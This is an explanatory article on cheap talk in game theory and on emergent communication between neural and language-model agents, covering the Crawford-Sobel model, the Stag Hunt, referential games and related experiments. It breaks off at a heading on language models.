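# Cheap talk between AI agents: when costless messages carry information

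## When can a message that costs nothing be believed?

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be verified by the listener. A job applicant's claim to be good at the work is cheap talk if no test or reference backs it up, and so is "I'll meet you at the station". Farrell (1987) used the phrase in this sense in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*. Many of the messages that AI agents exchange before they act also fit the definition. When two language models negotiate in plain text, their messages cost them nothing, and unless someone adds a rule, neither is bound by what it wrote. In costly signalling, by contrast, the sender bears a cost that a sender with something to hide would not, as when an able worker earns a degree that a less able one would find too hard.

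In *Cheap Talk*, an introduction for economists, Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out that talk is "cheap" only in the sense that sending a message is free. Once a listener reacts to the message, it affects what everybody gets, and a listener who acts on a false belief may hurt the speaker as well. So a speaker who has no qualms about lying can still have good reason to tell the truth.

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do, and a payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for a player. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Many games have several equilibria, and players may fail to reach any of them. Adding cheap talk to a game doesn't change its payoffs, so a message can matter only by changing what the listener does.

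### Reporting a fact

The simplest setting is a sender-receiver game, in which one player knows something and sends a message, and the other sees only the message and acts. Farrell and Rabin imagine a company that has to place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an easy one. Sally knows her own ability, while the company thinks high and low ability are equally likely. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she tells the truth, because a misinformed company would put her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the company will learn nothing from her message.

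Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens between these extremes. In the standard version of their model the sender learns a true value w, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. She sends a message, and the receiver chooses an action a. The payoffs are:

Receiver: −(a − w)²

Sender: −(a − w − b)²

Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal action. The receiver's ideal action is w, and the sender's is w + b. Both players know b, the bias, which measures their conflict of interest.

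When b is above 0, the sender cannot reveal everything in equilibrium. Suppose she always reported w exactly and the receiver believed her. With b = 0.12, a sender who had seen 0.50 could report 0.62 and get exactly the action she wanted. Subtracting 0.12 from every report wouldn't help the receiver, because the sender would then add another 0.12. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can still be useful because a message need not have a precise meaning. If only a few claims are available, the smallest possible exaggeration may be too big to be attractive.

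In an example from Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, the true value is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and the sender's ideal action is higher than the true value by b = 3/16. When the value is 0, claiming it is ¼ leads to an action 1/16 away from her ideal, while honesty leads to one 3/16 away, so she lies. If b is less than 1/8, the same lie overshoots her ideal by more than honesty falls short, and she can be fully truthful. On a continuous scale, there is always a lie small enough to benefit the sender, so she has to be vague.

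Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model has the same form. The sender in effect cuts the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reveals only which interval the true value lies in. This is a partition equilibrium, and its intervals follow from a short calculation. Take three neighbouring boundaries r, s and t, in rising order. A receiver who learns that w lies between r and s does best to choose the midpoint, (r + s)/2, and on learning that it lies between s and t he chooses (s + t)/2. A sender whose true value is exactly s must be indifferent between these two actions. If she strictly preferred the upper one, senders just below s would prefer it as well, and the boundary would not hold. With squared losses, indifference means that her ideal action, s + b, lies halfway between the two:

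s + b = ½ [(r + s)/2 + (s + t)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives:

t − s = (s − r) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The sender is always biased upward, and she refrains from claiming the next interval only because its midpoint is too high even for her, which requires that interval to be wide. So reports of low values are more precise than reports of high ones.

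The same rule limits how many intervals can fit. If there are N of them and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), and this sum must equal 1. For L to be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest possible number of intervals is the largest whole number N that meets this condition, or in closed form

N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

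When b = 0.12, two intervals fit because 2 × 0.12 × 2 × 1 = 0.48 is less than 1, but three do not because 2 × 0.12 × 3 × 2 = 1.44 is more than 1. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1], and the receiver answers with 0.13 or 0.63. A sender at 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so she is indifferent. A sender at 0.20 wants 0.32 and prefers 0.13, while a sender at 0.30 wants 0.42 and prefers 0.63. No sender gains by lying, although every sender wants an action 0.12 higher than the one the receiver would choose if he knew w.

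*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) runs this model on eight language models and calculates the most informative equilibrium for several levels of bias. The last row below follows from the same formula.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries inside the range | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
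| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Even a bias of one hundredth of the range limits the sender to at most seven distinct messages. The vagueness hurts the sender too. At b = 0.12, her average loss is about 0.050. If she could commit in advance to reporting the exact truth, the receiver would believe her and she would lose only b², about 0.014. Crawford (1998) notes in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that a sender's freedom to lie can hurt her.

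### Babbling

The single interval in the table's last row is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap talk game has one, because the sender has no reason to send informative messages if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to pay attention if they are uninformative. In the Crawford and Sobel model, babbling is the only equilibrium when b is 0.25 or more, because a second interval would have to be at least as long as the whole range.

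Below that level, informative equilibria exist alongside babbling, but some recent papers on language models get this wrong. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, write that classical theory predicts babbling "as the only equilibrium outcome" when incentives diverge. In fact, a divergence of 0.12 allows two informative messages, and one of 0.01 allows seven. A few months later, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, correctly say that cheap talk allows babbling but can inform when interests are close enough. Anyone who reads experiments believing that only babbling is possible will mistake every informative message between agents with different goals for a departure from the theory.

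Both players have a reason to prefer the informative equilibrium to babbling. At b = 0.12 the receiver's average loss is 0.035 with two intervals and 0.083 with babbling, and the sender's is 0.050 and 0.098. This shared preference does not guarantee that they will reach the informative equilibrium. Wolitzky's slides describe a more formal argument for expecting it, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which rules out an equilibrium if a sender with the lowest possible value would gain by proving it. Under babbling, a sender at 0 wants an action of 0.12 but gets 0.50, so she would much rather prove her value and get 0. With two intervals she already gets 0.13, so she would not gain by proving her value. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, reached a similar result by giving the sender a second way to report, on which lying carries a small cost. As that cost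 shrinks towards zero, the most informative equilibrium survives, and babbling survives only where it is the sole equilibrium.

Farrell and Rabin rely on the fact that people share a language. In the first version of Sally's story, babbling would require the company to treat "my ability is high" as gibberish, although Sally has no motive to deceive. They find this absurd. Listeners start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

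Agents that begin with meaningless symbols have no established meanings to start from, so they may end up babbling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), explains that two agents that ignore the channel between them after training have settled into one of the game's equilibria, so the training has not malfunctioned. A bigger channel won't fix this. Something has to move the agents towards a different equilibrium, and the paper suggests that a small penalty for sending messages can do it, though the messages are then no longer strictly cheap talk.

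### Announcing a plan

Unlike a fact that is fixed before anyone speaks, a plan can change when people talk about it, so Farrell and Rabin judge announcements of intent by two tests. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once she expects the listener to believe it. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In their example of pure coordination, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor one by the railway station. Meeting at a good restaurant is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at the station is worth 1, and eating alone is worth zero or less. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If she expects Roberto to believe her, she expects him to go there, so she wants to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because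 she would then eat alone. Her message passes both tests, so Roberto can safely act on it. Talking also works better here than relying on the place everyone thinks of first, which might be the station.

The tests apply to one speaker at a time. Suppose Susan and Roberto prefer different restaurants, but each cares most about eating together, and both speak at once. Each announcement is credible by itself, but if they name different places, the announcements don't settle where to meet. Farrell showed in 1987 that cheap talk in such games brings partial coordination, and that even a small conflict of interest keeps it from being complete.

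Two other games have become standard in research on AI agents. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lorè and colleagues use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in both games. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 5 if both cooperate by hunting the stag, and a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, those two payoffs are swapped.

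| What the player and the other do | Player's payoff in the Stag Hunt | Player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag / both cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Player hunts hare, other hunts stag / player defects, other cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Both hunt hare / both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Player hunts stag, other hunts hare / player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 0 |

The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects her partner to believe it expects him to hunt stag, and she then gets 5 from hunting stag but only 3 from hunting hare. It is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare also wants to be believed. She gets 3 if her partner hunts stag and 1 if he does not. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that the message therefore tells the listener nothing, since both kinds of hunter would send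 it. According to Lo's *Language and Coordination Games* (2007), Farrell had held that a self-committing message deserves belief, whereas Aumann required it to be self-signalling as well.

The disagreement is largely about when the speaker decides what to hunt. If she decides before she speaks, Aumann is right that her words reveal nothing about her choice. If she decides afterwards and thinks she has convinced her partner, she no longer has any reason to hunt hare. Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but still suspected that talk would do a lot to help the hunters coordinate. Experiments with people tend to support their general view. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, a laboratory study of three simple games, found that cheap talk led to more cooperation and better coordination than no information, though the size of the effect varied with the game.

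The size of the payoffs also matters. Farrell and Rabin's Stag Hunt pays 9 for a shared stag, 8 for hunting rabbits while the other hunts stag, 7 when both hunt rabbits and 0 for hunting stag alone. With these payoffs, a hunter should go for stag only if she is more than seven-eighths sure that her partner will too. If the payoffs are instead 5, 3, 1 and 0, in the same order, she only needs to be more than one-third sure. An announcement needs to create much less confidence in the second game, so agents that both hunt stag there have passed only an easy test of whether talk builds trust.

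In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. If the listener believes it and cooperates, the speaker gets 5 by defecting and 3 by keeping her word. A speaker who intends to defect also wants him to believe it, because his cooperation raises her payoff from 1 to 5. Even a listener who trusted her completely would do better to defect. In a single round, talk can't change the outcome unless a commitment device penalises a breach or removes the option to defect. Yet people often cooperate in experiments with this game. Farrell and Rabin attribute this to many players behaving as if they cared about returning cooperation, which in effect turns the game into a coordination game.

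A promise that would not be credible in a single round can be more credible when the game is repeated. Farrell and Rabin consider two rival firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," meaning that each will hold back until the other cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, this arrangement is an equilibrium and the offer is self-committing. It is usually not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat next month would also like its rival to hold back. This makes the promise roughly comparable to "I will hunt stag". Antitrust law discourages such conversations between competitors, and Farrell and Rabin thought that the experimental evidence generally supported the law.

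## How do agents with no shared language learn to signal?

Sally and her employer both speak English, so she only has to worry about whether the company will believe her. Two newly built neural networks start with symbols that have no meanings and have to develop a code through training. Researchers call the study of this process emergent communication. Its standard set-up comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described games in which a sender and a receiver share the goal of picking out the right object. *GlossoGen* (2026), a paper on invented languages among language models, traces the field from Lewis through simulations of language evolution in the 1990s to the first work with deep neural networks in 2016. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, dates the upsurge in research to 2016 to 2018.

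Game theorists ask whether agents that already had an informative code would keep using it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that people who train agents ask whether the agents will learn one at all.

### Why the first signal is hard to learn

A useful signal pays off only if the listener already interprets it correctly. Suppose a sender uses a symbol that could identify the right object, but the symbol means nothing to the listener, who picks the wrong one. The sender gets no reward and becomes less likely to use that symbol again. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards are rare because the sender has to happen on a useful message at the same time as the listener happens on the right response to it.

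In one example, two agents each see a random digit, 0 or 1. One agent, the sender, sends a one-bit message, and the other, the listener, then chooses between two actions. Both get a reward of either +1 or −1, depending on the two digits and the action. If the listener ignores the message, it is right half the time whatever it does, so the sender's average reward is zero whichever message it sends. Trial and error then gives the sender no reason to prefer one message to another.

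An accidental regularity in the messages may not be enough to break this deadlock. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the listener has a single best action without any message, nearly random messages shift the odds too little to change that action, so the listener does best to ignore them. Many training methods also reward varied behaviour to make agents explore, which keeps the messages close to random.

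Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of learning a code. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is treated like any other action. Each agent's network estimates the reward that would follow each possible message, and the agent usually sends the one with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random.

In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender's network passes a number directly to the listener's network during training. When the listener misjudges the value of an action, the training procedure calculates how a slightly different number would have reduced the error and sends this correction back through the channel. The sender therefore learns which way to change its message, not just whether the round went well. In the two-digit example, these corrections don't cancel out because they depend on what the listener saw and did. After training,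 positive numbers are converted to 1 and all others to 0, so the channel carries only discrete symbols. This conversion loses little information because noise in the channel during training pushes the numbers towards the extremes.

The main test was a riddle about prisoners in isolated cells. Each day the warden picks a prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can see the switch and flip it, and he can announce that every prisoner has been in the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong. In the computer version, the agents get 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if time runs out.

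With three prisoners and six days, RIAL and DIAL both learned an optimal strategy within 5,000 games, whether the agents shared one network or each had their own. In DIAL's strategy, a prisoner who enters after the second day can tell from the switch whether one or two prisoners have been there before. With four prisoners and ten days, where each prisoner has 4^88,572 possible strategies, DIAL with a shared network did best, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In another task, two agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they had seen, one bit at a time. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn the task.

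DIAL's advantage depends on access to the inside of the listener's network. Eccles and colleagues object that such training in effect treats several agents as a single entity. Two companies whose agents negotiate with each other would be unlikely to share that access. RIAL with separate networks is much closer to cheap talk between independent parties, but that version performed poorly.

### What the symbols came to mean

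In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained pairs of agents to play a referential game with photographs of 463 everyday things, such as cats, apples and cars, using 100 pictures of each. In each round, the sender sees two pictures, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver sees the same two pictures in random order and picks one. Both get 1 if it is the target and 0 if it isn't, so their interests are identical. After 50,000 training games, the pairs succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of test rounds.

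The size of the code depended on the design of the sender's network. A generic network used only two symbols, even when 100 were available. A network built to compare the two pictures feature by feature used up to 58. To find out what the symbols meant, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each, and checked how closely the groups matched 20 categories, such as mammals or weapons. The best match was 46 per cent, 27 points above chance. The match for the two-symbol codes was about 20 per cent, about 15 points above chance, and their symbols seemed to separate living things from non-living ones.

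The symbols must have conveyed more than whether the target was alive. Otherwise, the receiver would have had to guess when shown pictures of a cow and a cat. At least about half of random pairs would be both living or both non-living, so the agents would have succeeded in at most about three-quarters of rounds, but they succeeded in 99 per cent. The sender sees both pictures, so it can use a symbol to compare them, for instance to indicate that the target is the brighter one. Almost any visual property would work for such a comparison.

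Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, examined the two agents' internal representations of the pictures and found support for this suspicion. The representations matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture what kind of object the pictures showed. The agents even succeeded when the pictures contained only random noise, which *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) takes as evidence that they relied on low-level properties that make no sense to people.

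Lazaridou and colleagues had already tried two remedies. The first was to show the agents different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as a Chihuahua to the sender and a Boston terrier to the receiver, so that they couldn't rely on the details of one image. Success rates stayed between 92 and 100 per cent, and the match with human categories improved slightly. The second, stronger remedy was to have the sender alternate between the game and ordinary image labelling, which raised the match to 70 per cent. The researchers then showed human volunteers new pairs of pictures, each with the sender's word. Most of the pictures showed things the sender had not learned to label. The volunteers chose the right picture 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All ten volunteers understood when the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea.

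Without such help, agents have no reason to invent a language that people can follow. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) reports that most of the codes its agents invented earned nearly perfect rewards but were neither interpretable nor compositional (in a compositional code, parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning). Agents may not even need to understand a signal in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), the sender and the receiver act in separate environments and share only the signal and the reward, yet they learn to coordinate while interpreting the signals differently.

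### When messages only look informative

In a referential game, success proves that information got through, because the receiver has no other way to identify the target. When agents can also act and see things for themselves, it is harder to tell whether their messages carry information. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where an agent's behaviour changes with the messages it receives. Most measures in use at the time detected only positive signalling.

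Their agents played games in which each chose one of several actions and a table gave the payoffs. The agents' interests overlapped only in part, and the payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents saw the whole table, exchanged costless messages and then acted at the same time. The researchers measured how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action, with 0 meaning nothing. The results for games with two actions per agent were as follows.

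| How the agents trained | Dependence between message and action |
|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 |
| With every message replaced by a random one before delivery | 0.198 |
| With the message-producing layer left untrained | 0.171 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

Under normal training, the agents seem to announce their plans, because their messages tend to reflect the actions they are about to take. This link is practically as strong when no real message ever reaches the other agent, so it can't have arisen because it helped anybody. It arose because the network computed each agent's messages and actions from the same internal layers, which had learned to sort games by the action the agent was going to take. Any message computed from those layers will tend to reflect that action, even if the part that produces messages is untrained. When separate networks produced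 the messages and actions, the effect almost vanished.

Lowe and colleagues exposed the illusion with a causal test. They held the game fixed, tried every message that one agent could have sent, and recorded how the other agent's choice of action changed. In about 89 per cent of the two-action games, and in nearly all of the larger ones, changing the message made practically no difference. The listener had little use for the messages because it could predict the other agent's action just as well from the payoff table. Lowe and colleagues also warn against the simpler test of cutting the channel after training and seeing whether the agents do worse. Neural networks can fail on any unfamiliar input, so the agents may do worse without messages even if the messages never contained anything useful.

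Eccles and colleagues added two incentives to training, one for the sender to vary its messages with its situation and one for the listener to vary its actions with the messages. These incentives don't favour any particular code, and most ways of satisfying them don't help with the task, but they get the agents to start using the channel.

### When the agents want different things

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own values for the items, hidden from the other. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and if they ran out of turns, both got nothing. In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals. These were not cheap talk, because a proposal bound its maker if the other agent accepted it. In other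 versions the proposals were hidden, and the agents could exchange only non-binding strings of symbols with no preset meaning.

Selfish agents, each trained on its own reward, gained nothing from the symbols. They got 0.75 of the highest possible joint reward with the symbols and 0.77 with no channel. When they could see each other's proposals as well as the symbols, they got 0.87. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards got 0.99 with symbols alone and 0.95 with no channel. That gain looks small because agents that share their rewards already do well without a channel by using simple strategies, such as letting one agent take everything it values.

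The contents of the messages are better evidence. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' hidden values from their messages. It was right 81 per cent of the time for one of the reward-sharing agents and 26 per cent for the other, compared with 20 per cent for guesses made without the messages. The first agent reported its values, and the second used them to put together a deal. The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, so their messages carried almost no information about their values.

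Cao and colleagues concluded that agents must be cooperative for a language to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel in support, although that model rules out informative talk only above a certain level of bias. They also suspected that selfish agents might do better in a repeated game, where one agent could punish the other for misleading it.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, challenged this conclusion with a game that let them set the conflict of interest precisely. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round, but the receiver sees only the sender's message, a single symbol, before it picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. Their interests are identical at b = 0 and fully opposed at b = 180, where the two losses always add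 up to 180 degrees. If the message carries no information, each agent's average loss is 90 degrees.

The researchers trained the agents separately at seven levels of bias. They did not use DIAL's method of passing the receiver's errors back to the sender, because it would have given the sender an unfair advantage. The agents still learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted. More information got through when the bias was smaller, and at around 120 degrees the amount became erratic and negligible. These are the best results from 100 combinations of training settings at each level, so they show that standard methods can produce communication between selfish agents, but not how often.

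There is a theoretical reason the codes never settled down. In Crawford and Sobel's model, each interval must be 4b longer than its neighbour on one side. Following this rule all the way round a circle would require the first interval to be longer than itself, so no such set of intervals can be an equilibrium. The sender therefore always has a reason to shift its code, and the receiver has to keep up. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that this kind of learning never leads to a stable language when preferences are misaligned, whereas aligned interests guarantee the agents a minimum payoff. Agents with different goals can still pass on useful information while their code drifts, as also happened in simulations of simple learners in the original Crawford and Sobel game.

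Messages can also carry information that helps the receiver but hurts the sender. When Noukhovitch and colleagues let the message be any real number, the agents' total loss fell, but at biases of 120 and 150 degrees the receiver was landing almost exactly on its own target. At 120 degrees, the receiver's loss is then nearly 0 and the sender's is about 120. The total is well below the 180 degrees they would lose without information, yet the sender is 30 degrees worse off. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation and use the word "communication" only when both agents benefit. The causal test can't be used to distinguish manipulation from communication, since the receiver responds to the messages in both cases.

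The researchers suggest picking the training run with the lowest sum of squared losses, which favours an even split. At 120 degrees, losses of 60 each give 7,200, while losses of 0 and 120 give 14,400. But two agents that exchange no information score 16,200, so this measure still ranks a run that exploits the sender above one with no communication. The researchers acknowledge that one still has to check that each agent gains.

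They then returned to the negotiation over peppers and cherries. With help from the original team, they reproduced the results for visible proposals but not those for free symbols. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, with or without the symbols. To find out why, they replaced the symbols with a simpler channel, through which each agent could reveal or hide any part of its current proposal. Learning to reveal everything would have been easy, and the second agent tended to show its proposals, but the first learned to hide all of its own. Hiding them benefited the first agent, because it took most of the items when nobody communicated and got less when the proposals were visible.

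Noukhovitch and colleagues changed how a negotiation ends. An agent could no longer accept an offer directly, and the two had a deal only when one repeated the other's latest proposal. Without communication, both did badly. When they could send costless symbols, the selfish agents learned to use them and both earned more, although their rewards fluctuated and the total stayed low. This result refutes the idea that agents must share rewards before they can learn to signal. However, the new rule also made the game more cooperative, since the agents had to match each other's proposals to earn anything, so the result doesn't show that communication would have helped in the original game.

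### Frozen language models

All of these agents were small networks that learned by adjusting their weights. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (September 2026), Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya ran a referential game with two language models whose weights never changed. GLM-5 was the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the receiver. Each message had to be a fixed number of characters from a two-letter alphabet, so the models couldn't use English. The only feedback either model got after each round was whether the receiver had picked the right object. A separate program then rewrote each model's instructions based on its past rounds.

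In the easier game, an object was a string of four letters, each with eight possible values, and a message had twelve characters, exactly enough for a block of three per letter. The receiver chose among eight candidates and was right 90.6 per cent of the time on objects that had not appeared in training. A receiver that had no code and only looked for repeated blocks would have scored 58.9 per cent. Both sets of instructions ended up containing the same code in plain text that a person could read.

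In the harder game, each object had three letters with six possible values each, and messages had only eight characters, one too few to encode each letter separately. The models had to treat the whole object as a number in base six and write it in binary. At first they were right 11.2 per cent of the time, against 5.6 per cent without a code. When the researchers gave the receiver the sender's rule, it scored 96.8 per cent on rounds from the game, so it could do the arithmetic, but it couldn't discover the rule from so few successes. The sender was stuck too. The rewriting program proposed a base-six code early on, but in the failed runs it rejected the code because the receiver was still guessing and the score did not improve. RIAL had faced the same obstacle ten years earlier.

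Anand and colleagues then penalised the sender for using one message for two objects, kept the receiver's successes in its memory for longer, and trained the sender first. When Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions, one of ten runs reached 87.8 per cent, while the other nine averaged 14.1 per cent. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87.3 per cent.

Unlike the earlier networks, the models already knew binary numbers and arithmetic, and the experiment can't show how much of the code came from that knowledge. Anand and colleagues chose two different models so that shared weights alone couldn't explain a shared code. But in each run a single model rewrote the instructions for both sides, and its tendencies may have led both to the same code. The sender and receiver also shared every reward, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

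## Do AI agents report private facts when their interests differ from the listener's?

Selfish networks can learn to pass on information in the circular game, but that game has no stable code to compare theirs with. Crawford and Sobel's original game does have one, so researchers can calculate the most informative equilibrium at each level of bias and check whether players reveal more or less than it allows. They have done this for simple learning programs, people and language models. The programs end up close to equilibrium, while people reveal more than that. Language models reveal almost everything, though mostly not by telling the literal truth.

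The measure for the programs and the language models is normalised mutual information, the share of uncertainty about the true value that a message removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

### Simple learning programs

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) used one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning for both players. The true value is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, each equally likely. The sender picks one of six symbols, and the receiver picks one of 11 actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The payoffs are squared losses, as in the standard model.

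The sender keeps a score for every pairing of a true value with a symbol, and the receiver keeps one for every pairing of a symbol with an action. After each round, each player updates only the score of the pairing it used, moving it a tenth of the way towards the payoff it got. Both players usually choose the option with the highest score, and they try others less often over time. They have no other memory, so neither can punish the other for an earlier lie.

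Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 pairs of agents at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. Every pair settled into stable behavior, typically within a million rounds, and most reached an exact equilibrium. The exceptions occurred near the bias above which full revelation is no longer an equilibrium and near the bias above which babbling is the only equilibrium. Even there, a player could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best reply.

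The pairs communicated less information as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. At lower biases, they fell further short of the most informative one. Full revelation is an equilibrium on this grid up to a bias of 0.1, half the gap between values, for the same reason as in Wolitzky's four-value example. Yet the pairs revealed everything only when the bias was almost zero. By about 0.05, they had moved to a less informative equilibrium, the best available just above 0.1. Pairs that explored for longer came closer to the most informative equilibrium.

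On the grid, babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias b is above 0.3, compared with 0.25 or more in the continuous model. As b rises, the last informative code that can still be an equilibrium separates the lowest value from all the others. In the continuous model, the lowest interval shrinks towards the single point 0, and the receiver's reply to the other message approaches 0.5. A sender at 0 wants the action b, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5 only if b is below 0.25. On the grid, the five values above 0 average 0.6, so the receiver replies to the other message with 0.6, and the sender at 0 is willing to identify itself until b reaches 0.3.

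*The Algorithmic Advantage* reports a different outcome when a similar learning sender faces a receiver that knows the sender's current strategy and always gives the best reply. In the simulations, the sender uses one symbol for all values above some threshold and reveals those below it almost completely. The symbols for the low values keep changing, because the sender gains by using the symbol for the value just above, yet both players do better than in the best equilibrium. This sender also never stops experimenting, while Condorelli and Furlan's players eventually do. Either the receiver or the continued experimentation could explain why only Condorelli and Furlan's pairs settle down, so their result may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

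Condorelli and Furlan also found a case in which talk hurt the receiver. When they made low values more likely than high ones, the receiver got a lower payoff than it would have under babbling, and the sender got a higher one. They had no convincing explanation, but suspected that this happened because the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from.

### People

*Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) describes an experiment in which the true value was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender named a set of possible values, and the receiver saw one value drawn at random from that set, then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when their interests were further from the receivers'. But the messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied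 on them more than they should have. Both were true even when interests differed so much that the only equilibrium was babbling, in which messages carry no information.

Even so, the players' average payoffs were close to the equilibrium payoffs. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* that both sides would have gained if the receivers had interpreted the extra information correctly.

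The survey describes an explanation that Cai and Wang tested, in which people start from the truth and reason a few steps away from it. The most naive sender reports the true value, and the most naive receiver believes her. A sender one step on expects to be believed, so she names whatever value will get her the action she wants. A receiver one step on corrects for this, and a sender two steps on exaggerates more. When the bias is large, a sender two steps on says "9" whatever the true value is, and "9" was by far the most common message. Cai and Wang could classify 75 per cent of their subjects by the number of steps they took, and most of the senders in that group took one or two. Messages carry information because some people stop reasoning early, but this doesn't raise average payoffs much because naive senders seldom meet naive receivers.

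Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes in a similar game and found more support for this account. The senders looked too much at the payoffs for the true value, and their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. Blume, Lai and Lim think this could reflect either guilt or mental effort. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because senders in an older experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle still revealed more in the last five of 40 rounds than any equilibrium allows.

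Most of these experiments made people send numbers, which may have pushed them to be too precise. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 people and hidden numbers from −100 to 100. The sender wanted an action either 40 or 80 higher than the hidden number. Some senders chose a number on a slider, and others could type whatever they liked. Minozzi and Woon expected free text to bring people closer to equilibrium because it made it easy to be vague.

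The receiver's action was more closely correlated with the hidden number when messages were free text (0.64) than when they were numbers (0.47). Half of the rounds used the larger bias, at which the only equilibrium is babbling, where messages carry no information, so the correlation in those rounds should have been zero. Language models exaggerate by adding an amount to the hidden number, as senders in earlier experiments tended to do, according to Minozzi and Woon.

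### Language models

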